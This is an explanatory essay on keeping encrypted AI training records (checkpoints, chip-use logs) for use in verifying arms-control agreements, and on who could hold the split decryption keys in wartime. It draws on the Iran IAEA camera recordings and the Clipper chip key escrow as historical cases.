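# Who could hold sealed AI development records during a war: neutral custodians and split keys

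## What are sealed AI development records, and what can go wrong in keeping them?

A sealed record of AI development is an encrypted file that documents which chips a state or company used to build an AI system, what data they processed, and what model resulted. The parties to an agreement decide in advance who may open the file and on what condition, and nobody reads it until that condition is met.

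The need for sealed records comes from arms control. States that agree to limit AI development will each want evidence that the other complied, but the best evidence (the model, and the code and data behind it) is also what a rival would most like to steal. Sealing a record preserves this evidence but delays when the other side can read it. This matters most if the parties go to war, because inspections are then likely to stop, and the question of who broke the limits will remain after the fighting ends. The depositor is the state or company whose work the record describes. The verifier is the party that will eventually read the record to check whether the depositor complied. A custodian is anyone who holds the encrypted record, part of its key, or both.

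All this is still a proposal. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). Neither step limits AI development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues 2026) surveys methods the two countries could use to check each other's promises and finds that some methods are more mature than others.

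### What a verifier would want to read

The idea of retaining the evidence goes back to Shavit (2023). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that developers of large models keep a training transcript, made up of the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the training data, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The developer keeps the transcript and at first reports only hashes of it, which are short fingerprints that can't be used to reconstruct it. If inspectors later ask for the transcript and the developer won't produce it, Shavit treats the refusal as a sign of guilt.

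Later reports on verification kept the transcript and added other records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds a registry of what each data centre's chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out how a verifier would test a transcript, and describes chips that certify the work they run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists rules that rival states might adopt, including one under which developers give an independent body the hashes of every checkpoint. Most of these designs leave the readable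 data with the developer, an arrangement made for peacetime.

Checkpoints and training logs let a verifier rerun part of the history. In the method Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains onward from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. An exact match is hard to get because chips round numbers in slightly different ways and orders, but it is possible, since Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 1 model on fully deterministic infrastructure. A verifier who opens the record ten years later may no longer have the same chips, so the log has to name the hardware, the software versions and the random seeds, and the archive should probably include the software itself.

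One known way to get past random sampling is to join parts of two different runs and present them as one. Only the join would fail the test, so a few random samples would probably miss it. Baker and colleagues favour running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as a check for abrupt jumps in the model's parameters. The verifier needs some trace of the whole run to do this.

Data hashes identify which datasets the developer used and take up almost no space, but rerunning a segment of training requires the actual text or images the model was trained on in that segment.

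Chip-use logs, by contrast, are meant to rule out undeclared work. A hundred thousand chips supply 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the log accounts for nearly all of them, and samples of the logged work check out, few chip-hours are left for a secret training run. Scher and Thiergart rate this kind of accounting as difficult overall, and it covers only chips the verifier knows about.

### Hashes, commitments and encryption

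A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its value, or to find a second file with the same value. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a checkpoint today as a commitment, which fixes the checkpoint's contents without revealing them. If the developer hands over a doctored file in ten years, the verifier can hash it and see that it doesn't match. One commitment can cover thousands of checkpoints. The developer hashes their hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until a single value, the Merkle root, remains. It can later prove that any one checkpoint belongs to the set without showing the others.

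A hash alone hides its content only if the content is hard to guess. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a hash of a single token, one of the word-pieces that make up a chatbot's output. If the vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, an attacker can hash them all and find the match. A short, formulaic log entry is vulnerable to the same kind of guessing, though model weights, the trillion or so numbers that training adjusts, are not. The usual remedy is to attach a long random number to the entry before hashing it, and to keep that number secret until the record is opened.

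Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a secret number, so that only someone who has the key can restore it. The scrambled file is called the ciphertext. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. Cankaya and colleagues give the speed of a specialised chip as 200 trillion hashes a second. A chip that tried keys at that rate would need on the order of 10^56 months to try them all.

### Three separate jobs

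Anyone who keeps a record for a later reader has to prove that nobody altered it, keep it from being lost, and control who reads it. Discussions of verification often treat these three jobs as one. A cryptographic commitment does only the first, so if the only copy of the record burns, there is no file left to check against the 32-byte value.

*OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme for auditing training carried out by an outside provider. The provider posts Merkle roots of its checkpoints, keeps the checkpoints itself, and opens the ones in the audit sample. The roots prevent the provider from swapping a checkpoint once it knows the sample, but they cannot restore a checkpoint it has deleted.

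The EU's AI Act leaves the same gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years and, in most cases, automatic logs for at least six months. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that neither provision requires them to keep the model itself working for that time.

A matching hash shows that a checkpoint is the file the depositor committed to, but not how that file was made. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) treats this limit as a basic weakness in how people vet AI models today. A depositor can commit to an invented history as easily as to a real one. To catch the invention, the verifier has to rerun part of the training or compare the record with an independent trace, such as the chip-use log. Both checks require the record itself in readable form.

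### A large file and a small key

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes (TB), so fifty checkpoints take up 100 TB. An encrypted archive of that size will serve as a running example.

Two bytes per parameter covers only the weights. Resuming training exactly also requires the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter, and Shavit recommended including it. An OpenSFS (2026) presentation on the MLPerf storage benchmark lists an 18 TB checkpoint for a one-trillion-parameter model, nine times the size of the weights. At that size, the 100 TB archive holds five full checkpoints instead of fifty sets of weights. It may be better to store a mixture, such as two full checkpoints and thirty-two sets of weights. A verifier could then rerun training from either full checkpoint and compare the result with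 the next set of weights.

| Item | Size | What fits into 100 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model, weights only | 2 TB | 50 |
| The same with optimizer state | 18 TB | 5 |
| Outgoing traffic of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs (upper bound) | 1,260,000 TB a year | about 42 minutes |
| Hashes of that traffic (upper bound) | 200,000 TB a year | a little over 4 hours |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | |

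The traffic figures come from Cankaya and colleagues, who assume very wasteful formatting and expect better data management to cut the figures by orders of magnitude. Even with that reduction, an archive of this kind will not hold raw traffic, though it could hold the traffic's Merkle roots.

Fifty checkpoints are also a small fraction of what a training run saves. *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), from the data storage trade association SNIA, models a cluster of 100,000 GPUs as saving 2,000 to 2,500 checkpoints a day, mainly so that training can resume after a hardware failure. Lockwood, of the storage company VAST Data, counted more than 85,000 checkpoints across 40 real training jobs, or roughly 2,100 per job. A depositor with something to hide would leave out the incriminating checkpoints if it chose the fifty itself. Baker and colleagues suggest a procedure for stored data that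 would also work for checkpoints. The depositor hashes everything, the verifier picks among the hashes without seeing the data behind them, and the depositor stores whatever the verifier picked.

The key to the encrypted archive is 32 bytes long, about a three-trillionth of the archive's size, and fits on an index card. This difference in size makes outside custody practical, because the encrypted archive can be stored in many places, including some that nobody fully trusts, while custodians focus on guarding the key.

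In the system that Cankaya outlines, confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. This caution is reasonable because nobody can recall encrypted copies once they are abroad. If the key leaks years later, or the cipher turns out to be weak, every copy becomes readable. But keeping the data only at the site means that a fire or missile strike there can destroy the whole record.

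In the running example, copies of the ciphertext are stored in several countries, and seven custodians each hold a share, which is one part of the divided key. The threshold is four, so any four custodians can recover the key and open the archive. Three or fewer can learn nothing about the key from their shares. Threshold secret sharing, a technique from the 1970s, guarantees this mathematically.

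### Early disclosure, loss and blocked opening

Early disclosure means that someone reads the record before the agreed condition is met. This is worse for AI records than for an ordinary archive, because a checkpoint is a working model as well as evidence, and an enemy that obtains one in wartime can run it. Loss means that no complete copy of the ciphertext survives, or that too little of the key survives to open it. A blocked opening means that the condition is met and the ciphertext and enough of the key survive, but someone whose cooperation is needed refuses to help.

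A verifier may be unable to tell loss from blocked opening, since a custodian that does not want to open a record can report that its share burned. Shavit's presumption of guilt helps little here, because it works against a developer that refuses to hand over its own transcript. When a neutral custodian refuses or fails, the depositor may be innocent.

Precautions against one of these failures tend to make another more likely. Baker and colleagues list a short storage period, perhaps of days, among the remedies for leaks of sensitive data. That suits routine peacetime audits, but a record kept so briefly would be deleted before most wars ended. Tamper-sensitive hardware has a similar drawback. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify a treaty, describes monitoring processors that wipe their secrets when they detect an intrusion. Storing a custodian's share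 in such a device would protect it from theft, but anyone who wanted the record destroyed could easily erase that share by tampering with the device.

The simplest protection against loss is to give each of the seven custodians the whole key. The archive could then still be opened if any six were destroyed, but anyone who bribed, hacked or overran a single custodian could open it too.

To keep custodians from blocking the opening of the records, the parties could have the key released automatically on a fixed date, say ten years after sealing. But they would have to guess how long a war would last before it had begun, and if it was still going on in the tenth year, the release would give the depositor's models to its enemy.

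The threshold of four is a compromise among these dangers. An enemy has to obtain four shares to read the archive early, and the archive can still be opened after the war even if up to three custodians have lost their shares or refuse to use them.

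## Why not leave the records with the state that made them?

The depositor is the obvious custodian because it already has the checkpoints and logs, and it has more to lose from a theft than anyone else. If it keeps them, nobody has to agree on a foreign storage site or set up a new institution. If the depositor later refuses to open the record, Shavit's presumption of guilt applies. Baker and colleagues cite nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for this presumption, and add that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

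Storage also costs very little. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data a model processes in use, such as users' prompts, costs on the order of 0.01% as much as running the model on that data. They assume that the developer keeps the data for a month, on drives that cost $90 for 2 TB, and spreads the price of each drive over a year. At the same rate, ten years of storage would cost about 2% as much as running the model. The 100 TB archive in the running example would fit on fifty of these drives, which would cost $4,500.

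Baker and colleagues worry that data stored by the inspected party could leak. To reduce that risk, the developer could encrypt the data in a physically secure data centre, or store it in the country of whoever owns it. Large customers could keep their own logs and submit them on request, while small ones could declare that they complied. The developer could also keep only a random sample, for instance every item whose hash falls within a certain range. But a developer can make tiny changes to chosen items until their hashes fall within that range, and so pass off a hand-picked sample as a random one. None of these measures stops whoever holds the data from wiping it.

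### A declaration that stays at home

Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), show how a state can keep its own record without being able to alter it. Their example is North Korea, which American negotiators had asked for a detailed declaration of its nuclear weapons, materials and facilities. That declaration would have doubled as a target list if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole declaration at the start and then reveal it one site at a time.

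The scheme lays a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over a map of North Korea, though the country would probably declare 100 to 200 sites. For each point, North Korea places a commitment at the bottom of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that leads up to a single root hash. The commitment is either to a description of the site there or to a statement that there is none. North Korea publishes only the root. To reveal a site, it gives inspectors the description and the 18 hashes that link it to the root, and they learn nothing about any other point.

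A description can have an outer and an inner layer. The outer layer gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with a hash of the inner layer. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles and amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea can reveal the outer layer early and withhold the inner one until just before an inspection. Each commitment also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving the number.

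The empty points let the other side challenge the declaration. If the United States suspects activity at an undeclared place, it names the coordinates, and North Korea has to prove what it committed to for that point. An inspection can wait if the declaration lists a site there, but if it lists the point as empty, inspectors go at once to check.

The same design would suit AI records, with data centres and dates in place of map coordinates. Fifty data centres each logging one entry a day for ten years would produce 182,500 entries, which fit into a tree of the same depth as the North Korean one. A depositor could open one week of one data centre's log and keep the rest closed. Because a hash function may weaken over time, Philippe and colleagues let each side propose a function it trusts. The state then commits with a combination that stays secure as long as one of those functions does.

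Philippe and colleagues imagine North Korean diplomats arriving at the talks with a 256-bit message on a piece of paper, which stands for a complete database of the country's nuclear and missile programmes. Only this message, the root, leaves the country. Despite the paper's title, nobody holds the database in escrow, so the scheme has no remedy if North Korea deletes it or refuses to reveal the next site.

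Leaving the records with the state that made them may be tolerable in a negotiation. North Korea reveals sites in exchange for concessions, and if it stops revealing them, the concessions stop too. No such exchange applies to a record that is to stay closed until after a war. By then, a state that won may have nothing to fear from refusing to open it, and a state that lost may already be under every sanction its enemies can impose.

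### Iran's recordings, 2021 to 2022

Iran has tried home storage. In a 2015 deal, it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored the deal. The United States left in 2018, and from 2019 Iran dropped its commitments step by step. In December 2020 Iran's parliament ordered the government to end the additional inspections unless sanctions were lifted.

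Iran and the IAEA reached a compromise on 21 February 2021, according to a chronology by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). The cameras would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings and the IAEA would not see them. If the United States lifted its sanctions within three months, Iran would hand the recordings over. Otherwise it would delete them. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, played down the threat of deletion, reasoning that without an agreement there would be no confidence left anyway.

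The three months passed without a deal, and Iran extended the arrangement by a month instead of deleting the recordings. On the day of the extension, Grossi said that the data would stay in the IAEA's custody at each Iranian site. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador to international organisations in Vienna, wrote the same day that Iran's Atomic Energy Organization was keeping the same recordings. When the extension ran out in June, Gharibabadi warned that the IAEA was not entitled to them. A few days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran had not decided whether to delete them, as AFP's *Iran says 'no decision' taken to erase nuclear site tapes* (2021) reported.

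In September, the two sides agreed to a firmer arrangement. Inspectors could service the equipment and replace its storage media, which would stay in Iran under both an IAEA seal and an Iranian one, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, so neither side could look at the recordings without leaving evidence for the other. Arms Control Today's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure* explains that the IAEA would get the data only if the parties restored the 2015 deal.

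By then some of the recordings were already missing. In June 2021 apparent sabotage, which Iran blames on Israel, had damaged a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj. Inspectors did not see the workshop's four cameras until 4 September. One was in pieces, and its recording unit and storage medium were not among the remains, according to an IAEA report seen by Bloomberg (2021). An unnamed Iranian official replied that the sabotage had destroyed the storage device too, according to the Iranian news agency Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*. The IAEA had no way to tell whether the device had been destroyed or taken.

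Iran then kept the inspectors out of Karaj. Gharibabadi argued that the September deal covered only "identified equipment" and excluded Karaj because Iranian authorities were still investigating the sabotage (Euronews, 2021). The IAEA said the refusal violated the agreed terms. Replacement cameras were not installed until December, and Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* noted that the missing data was still an open question. The IAEA could not be certain whether the workshop had made anything in the meantime.

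All recording under the 2015 deal stopped in June 2022. The IAEA's board had passed a resolution demanding that Iran cooperate with an inquiry into undeclared sites, and Iran responded by telling the agency to remove the additional equipment. Inspectors removed 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems between 9 and 11 June and stored them under seal at the sites, according to the IAEA's September 2022 report in the same series. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the cameras would stay off until the parties restored the deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Seals Cameras Installed At Nuclear Facilities By UN Watchdog* (2022).

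### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in before the fighting ended on 24 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA once more stopped its work in Iran, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

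Nobody has publicly accounted for the sealed recordings since. In November 2022 the IAEA reported that they were still in Iran under its seal (IAEA 2022). Some had gone into storage that June at the Tehran Research Centre and at workshops in Isfahan. The 2025 strikes hit one building at the Tehran centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan, according to the IAEA's September 2025 report in the same series, which doesn't mention the recordings in its account of the damage. They may have burned there, or Iran may have moved them years earlier. Even if the containers survive, inspectors have to reach them to check the seals.

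By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA could not say what had become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which inspectors should normally verify every month under its guidelines.

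### What another custodian could have saved

The recordings from February 2021 to June 2022 are the part of the case most relevant to custody. A neutral state holding copies would have had to keep them sealed, because neither the original condition for release (an end to the sanctions) nor the later one (a restored deal) was met. Under the terms Iran announced in February 2021, it would even have had to delete them after three months. Iran did use the recordings as a bargaining chip, but the IAEA knew the conditions when it accepted the arrangement. Copies abroad would have survived the bombing, and Iran could not have deleted them on its own, but the IAEA still could not have read them.

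Iran also probably would not have let copies leave the country. The compromise it signed was so unpopular at home that parliament voted 221 to 6 to take up a report calling it a violation of the law, and in May 2021 the speaker said the IAEA would have no right to see or transfer the footage. If the IAEA had insisted on storage in a third country, there might have been no recordings at all after February 2021. Iran might have accepted encrypted copies more readily, since their foreign holders could not have watched them.

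Karaj shows that no custodian can protect records it hasn't yet received. Inspectors serviced the equipment every three months or so, and until they came, new footage existed only at the site. An outside archive would have lacked everything recorded since the last visit. AI records can be sent more often. If a depositor sent its encrypted logs abroad every day, the verifier would lose at most a day of logs in an attack on the data centre, though full checkpoints are so large that they might have to be sent less often.

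Much more of the lost knowledge had never been recorded. When the cameras were removed, the IAEA warned in its June 2022 report in the series that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. The interruption had lasted three years when the war began, and it continued afterwards. By September 2022 the IAEA expected to have considerable difficulty confirming Iran's stocks of centrifuges and heavy water, even if Iran handed over every record and the sealed data proved complete and accurate. On 31 May 2025, two weeks before the first strikes, the IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge (an unbroken account of what existed and where) about the production and stocks of centrifuges, their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it would not be able to restore it. It blamed more than four years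 without the monitoring that the 2015 deal provided for.

No custodian could have fixed that, because from June 2022 there was nothing to deposit. A chip-use log has the same weakness. If a depositor disconnects the monitors, the log stops, even if a custodian has kept the earlier entries safe. At a cluster of 100,000 chips, a four-week gap would leave 67 million chip-hours unaccounted for.

A good design can make a gap in the records visible at once. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state could sign a new commitment at regular intervals, each covering the hash of the previous one, which would commit the state to its whole history. If a depositor of AI records had to publish such a value every day, a missing value would not bring back the lost data, but it would alert the other parties by the next morning, while they could still demand an explanation or suspend their own obligations.

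### Refusal by a state under attack

Iran blames the breakdown in monitoring on the attacks and the threat of more. In a February 2026 letter quoted by the IAEA, it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under those conditions. It repeated the argument in November. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was publicly threatening to strike its nuclear facilities, but that it would return to its obligations once conditions allowed. According to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible blamed the victim and reversed cause and effect.

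Iran also fears what inspectors' information might be used for. In a letter to the IAEA, it objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and asked that the agency's work stay confidential. Grossi has rejected the claim that IAEA data enabled the attacks, calling it an "absurd narrative", according to Iran International. Whether or not the claim is true, it reflects the fear that Philippe, Glaser and Felten's scheme was meant to address for North Korea, that a declaration made for inspectors will be used to choose bombing targets.

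The argument explains only part of what happened. Iran cut off access to the recordings four years before the 2025 war and had the cameras removed three years before it, although the sabotage at Karaj had already given it some grounds for complaint. Bomb damage also doesn't fully explain the lack of access after the war. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it had no access to ten declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had not affected, not counting the Bushehr units. The IAEA also holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Still, a government that expects another attack has a plausible reason to keep its sites closed, whether or not it is hiding something.

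That weakens the presumption of guilt that the case for home storage depends on. The presumption works when an honest depositor has no good reason to refuse access, but war gives it one. A chip-use log shows which data centres did the most important work, so an honest depositor could say that opening it would give the enemy a list of targets, and a depositor that had cheated would say the same. The problem is worse if the verifier is also the attacker. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and was among the four powers demanding access to them in November 2026. If an enemy strike burned an AI depositor's only archive, the enemy could hardly treat the loss as proof of cheating.

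Waiting until the war ends removes part of the state's excuse for not producing the records, and keeping a copy of the ciphertext abroad removes another part. The depositor might accept such a copy if it alone held the key, but it could then quickly erase the key and claim a missile had destroyed it. To prevent that, someone else must also hold all or part of the key.

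## What did the Clipper chip show about splitting a key between two holders?

In April 1993 the United States government announced the Clipper chip, which manufacturers could build into telephones to encrypt conversations. To make sure it could still wiretap those calls, the government kept a copy of each chip's unique, permanent 80-bit key in two parts, each held by a different agency. An investigator with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both parts, rebuild the key and listen to the calls.

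AT&T had prompted the plan in 1992 by announcing a phone encryption device that would have made wiretaps useless. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would buy the device, so the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, hurriedly drew up an alternative. AT&T switched to the new chip, and the government agreed to buy many of the devices at over $1,000 each.

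In February 1994 the government adopted the system as a voluntary federal standard. *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a dictionary definition of escrow, in which a third person receives something and passes it on "only upon the fulfillment of a condition". NIST, part of the Commerce Department, was one of the two key holders. The other was the Treasury's Automated Systems Division, according to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994).

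### Splitting a key with XOR

Splitting the 80-bit key into two 40-bit halves would have been a poor way to divide it, because anyone holding one half would have had only about 1.1 trillion possibilities left to try. At 200 trillion guesses a second, the speed Cankaya and colleagues give for a hashing chip, trying them all would take about five thousandths of a second.

The government used XOR instead, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the key is 1011. A computer picks a random number of the same length, say 0110, as the first component. It then XORs the key with this number, bit by bit, to get the second component, 1101. XORing the two components gives the key again.

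| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Key | 1011 |
| First component (random) | 0110 |
| Second component (key XOR first component) | 1101 |
| First component XOR second component | 1011 |

A thief who steals 0110 has only a random number that the computer picked without regard to the key. A thief who steals 1101 also learns nothing about the key, because each of the sixteen possible keys would have produced 1101 for exactly one choice of the random number, and the computer was equally likely to pick any of those numbers. More computing power doesn't help a thief who has only one component.

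The guarantee fails if the computer uses the same random number to split two keys. Anyone who collects the two second components can XOR them together, which cancels out the random number and leaves the XOR of the two keys.

XOR also works for more than two holders. To divide a key among seven custodians, the computer picks six random numbers and computes a seventh so that all seven XOR to the key. Opening the archive then requires all seven numbers, and if one custodian loses its number, nobody can ever open the archive.

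Clipper's 80-bit keys would be too short to protect a record that has to stay closed for decades. A thousand chips, each testing 200 trillion keys a second, would test every possible key in about ten weeks.

### From the programming room to the wiretap

*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, gives the fullest account of how the holders handled the keys. Smid managed the programme at NIST, and Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the system for the government, so neither was a detached observer.

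Officers from each agency brought random numbers on sealed floppy disks to a secure room. A workstation combined these numbers with whatever the officers typed, and generated a key for each chip and the key's two components. A second machine then programmed the keys into the chips, at about 120 chips an hour. At least one officer from each agency had to be present throughout. If either needed to leave, even for a moment, everybody left, and the room stayed double-locked until officers from both agencies returned.

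The workstation encrypted the components before writing them to disk, using a key built from numbers that both agencies supplied, so neither agency could read even its own component without the other. The workstation made four copies of each component. Each agency's two officers carried two copies apiece back to their offices, and the agency stored two in a safe at its main site and two in a safe at a backup site. Every safe had two locks and took two people to open.

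These copies protected the components well against fire or a careless clerk. The programming room was a weaker point because one workstation there briefly held every complete key, although the standard called for each agency to generate its component independently. The officers ran a program to erase the keys after each session and locked the hard disks in a safe, but a workstation rigged beforehand could have copied everything. A sealed archive faces a similar risk when a computer encrypts the file and divides the key. This matters little if the computer belongs to the depositor, who has the unencrypted file anyway, but the depositor would have good reason to worry if a custodian or the verifier supplied it.

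The chip encrypted each call with a temporary key, not its permanent one. At the start of the call, it sent an access field (officially the Law Enforcement Access Field) containing the chip's serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the permanent key. A wiretapper who recorded the call could read the serial number with a special decryption machine, and then had to ask both agencies for their components of that chip's permanent key.

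The request was a written certification. It named the investigating agency and the people involved, stated the legal authority for the wiretap and how long it would last, and gave the serial numbers of the chip and the decryption machine. A government attorney had to confirm that the wiretap was authorised. Two officers from each agency then carried their disks to the monitoring site, checked the machine's serial number, and loaded the components along with an expiry date. When the wiretap ended, the investigator erased the key, and each agency received a confirmation. An agency that received no confirmation was to alert the Justice Department.

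Later versions would have sent the components electronically, aiming to decrypt calls within two hours of a valid request. By the summer of 1994, when Denning and Smid wrote, the agencies had not released any components for real use. We can therefore learn a lot from Clipper about a split-key design and how people received it, but little about how holders behave when a powerful government pressures them.

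### Who the holders answered to

NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports that nearly all of the companies and individuals who commented on the proposed standard opposed it. This overstates how many reached that view independently, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected and forwarded 225 of their 298 comments.

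Ten industry organisations and 199 individuals worried that the system would infringe individual rights, and some argued that the government could not be an independent holder. The two holders, in Commerce and the Treasury, both answered to the president, as did the Justice Department, which sponsored the system, the NSA, which designed it, and the FBI, which was to use it first. Splitting a key with XOR ensures that one holder alone learns nothing about it, but gives no protection when the same person can give orders to both holders. NIST replied that the technical benefits of the standard did not depend on who held the components, which was true of the encryption but did not answer the complaint. The government seems to have seen some merit in the objection, because by June 1994 a working group was considering holders outside the Cabinet departments, as NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee.

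The holders also had little to check before they released a component. They received a certification from the agency that wanted the key, with an assurance from a lawyer involved in the same investigation. According to Denning and Smid's summary of the rules, the holders "shall release" the components once they receive the certification. The summary mentions no requirement that they examine a judge's order themselves. The Justice Department would audit the releases afterwards, but its own investigators and lawyers were involved in many of the requests.

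Another complaint, from 15 industry organisations and 193 individuals, was that the encryption algorithm, Skipjack, was secret. The government kept it secret because anyone who knew it could have built phones that used it without depositing a key. The government let five outside experts, including Denning, examine Skipjack, and they found no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor, but everyone else had to trust their findings. A treaty archive doesn't need a secret algorithm, because the depositor agrees to the escrow and both sides can inspect a published cipher.

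Foreign customers had the least reason to trust the arrangement, since both key holders were part of the US government. NIST conceded that some would avoid the chip because the United States would keep access to their calls. It expected that the foreign governments most likely to buy the chip would be those that lacked the skill to make their own encryption and did not see the United States as their main threat. By contrast, a state that deposits records under a treaty with its chief rival would worry most about access by that rival or by a custodian friendly to it.

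### Blaze's forged access field

In 1994 Blaze asked what would stop someone from using the chip's encryption without giving the government a working access field. The NSA had given him sample computer cards containing a related chip, which he could test by connecting them to his own computer, but he had no access to the classified design.

The 128-bit access field held the 80-bit encrypted temporary key, the 32-bit serial number, and a 16-bit checksum, a short value computed from the other data so that the receiving chip could detect a corrupted field. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a field that passed this check. But it didn't have the sender's permanent key, so it could test only the checksum and couldn't verify that the encrypted temporary key was genuine.

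A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values. Blaze found that a computer could submit made-up fields to the chip until it accepted one, which took about that many attempts. The two parties could then communicate with the full strength of Skipjack, and an investigator who intercepted the field would get nothing useful from it, however well the two agencies guarded their components.

Denning and Smid put the time needed at about 42 minutes. They replied that this was too slow for a live phone call, and that AT&T's device had no connection for testing made-up fields and timed out after a short wait. They also expected that production versions of the card would count bad fields and could pause or lock after too many. NIST (1994) maintained in its own response that the technology had met the government's basic design objective.

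The reply is reasonable for phone calls, but much less so for stored data, because someone preparing an archive can easily wait 42 minutes. A longer checksum would have been a better remedy, since the same search would have taken about five years with 32 bits.

A user could also evade the system more simply, by encrypting a message with other software before sending it through a Clipper device. No checksum could have prevented this. NIST told the Senate that investigators would discover the inner layer of encryption only after removing the outer one.

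A depositor of AI records could do the same by encrypting the checkpoints with its own key before encrypting them again with the key that the seven custodians share. The custodians would not notice, because the 100 terabytes would look like random data either way. When four of them opened the archive after the war, they would find more random-looking data inside. The hash published at sealing would still match, because it was a hash of the useless file. The escrow is therefore useful only if someone checks what the depositor puts in.

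One remedy is to open a sample at the time of sealing. Suppose the archive holds fifty sets of weights, and the depositor encrypts each one separately before the verifier picks ten at random. Inspectors could decrypt those ten on the depositor's premises, so that nothing leaves the site, and test them against the training record. If ten of the fifty were useless, the inspectors would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one, or 69% if they sampled only five. The parties would also need proof that the custodians' shares combine to produce the right keys, which cryptography can supply without revealing the keys. The drawback of sampling is that the inspectors learn something about the models they open.

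### The case for escrow and the risks report

The government argued that court-authorised wiretaps were essential against organised crime, drug trafficking and terrorism, and that strong encryption would end such wiretaps. It said Clipper would preserve them and still protect people better than the existing federal standard, because its key was 24 bits longer, giving about 17 million times as many possible keys. Critics replied that criminals would use something else. NIST answered that the administration wanted the chip to be widely used, but the standard was voluntary and so could hardly ensure that.

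In May 1997 eleven specialists in cryptography and computer security, Blaze among them, published a broader criticism, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They argued that the trouble came from what governments wanted the systems to do, which was to give investigators fast access to almost everyone's communications without the users knowing. However the designers arranged the holders, somebody would have to protect very sensitive keys for a long time and still be able to produce them at short notice.

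Splitting the keys reduced this risk but did not remove it. In a second edition, Abelson and colleagues (1998) pointed out that splitting a key in two at least doubles the holders' costs, and that a two-hour deadline requires systems that can reassemble the parts quickly. Those systems and the reassembled key give an attacker new targets. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might submit requests, and holders would have little time to check whether each one was genuine.

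The report deliberately left open whether the benefits to law enforcement might justify these risks, so it doesn't refute the government's case. Blaze later reported that in 2010 American wiretappers encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases, and it never kept them from the evidence they wanted. Investigators could usually find the readable text or the keys on somebody's computer. Encryption was still early in its spread then, so the figure is better evidence about the fears of 1993 than about policing today.

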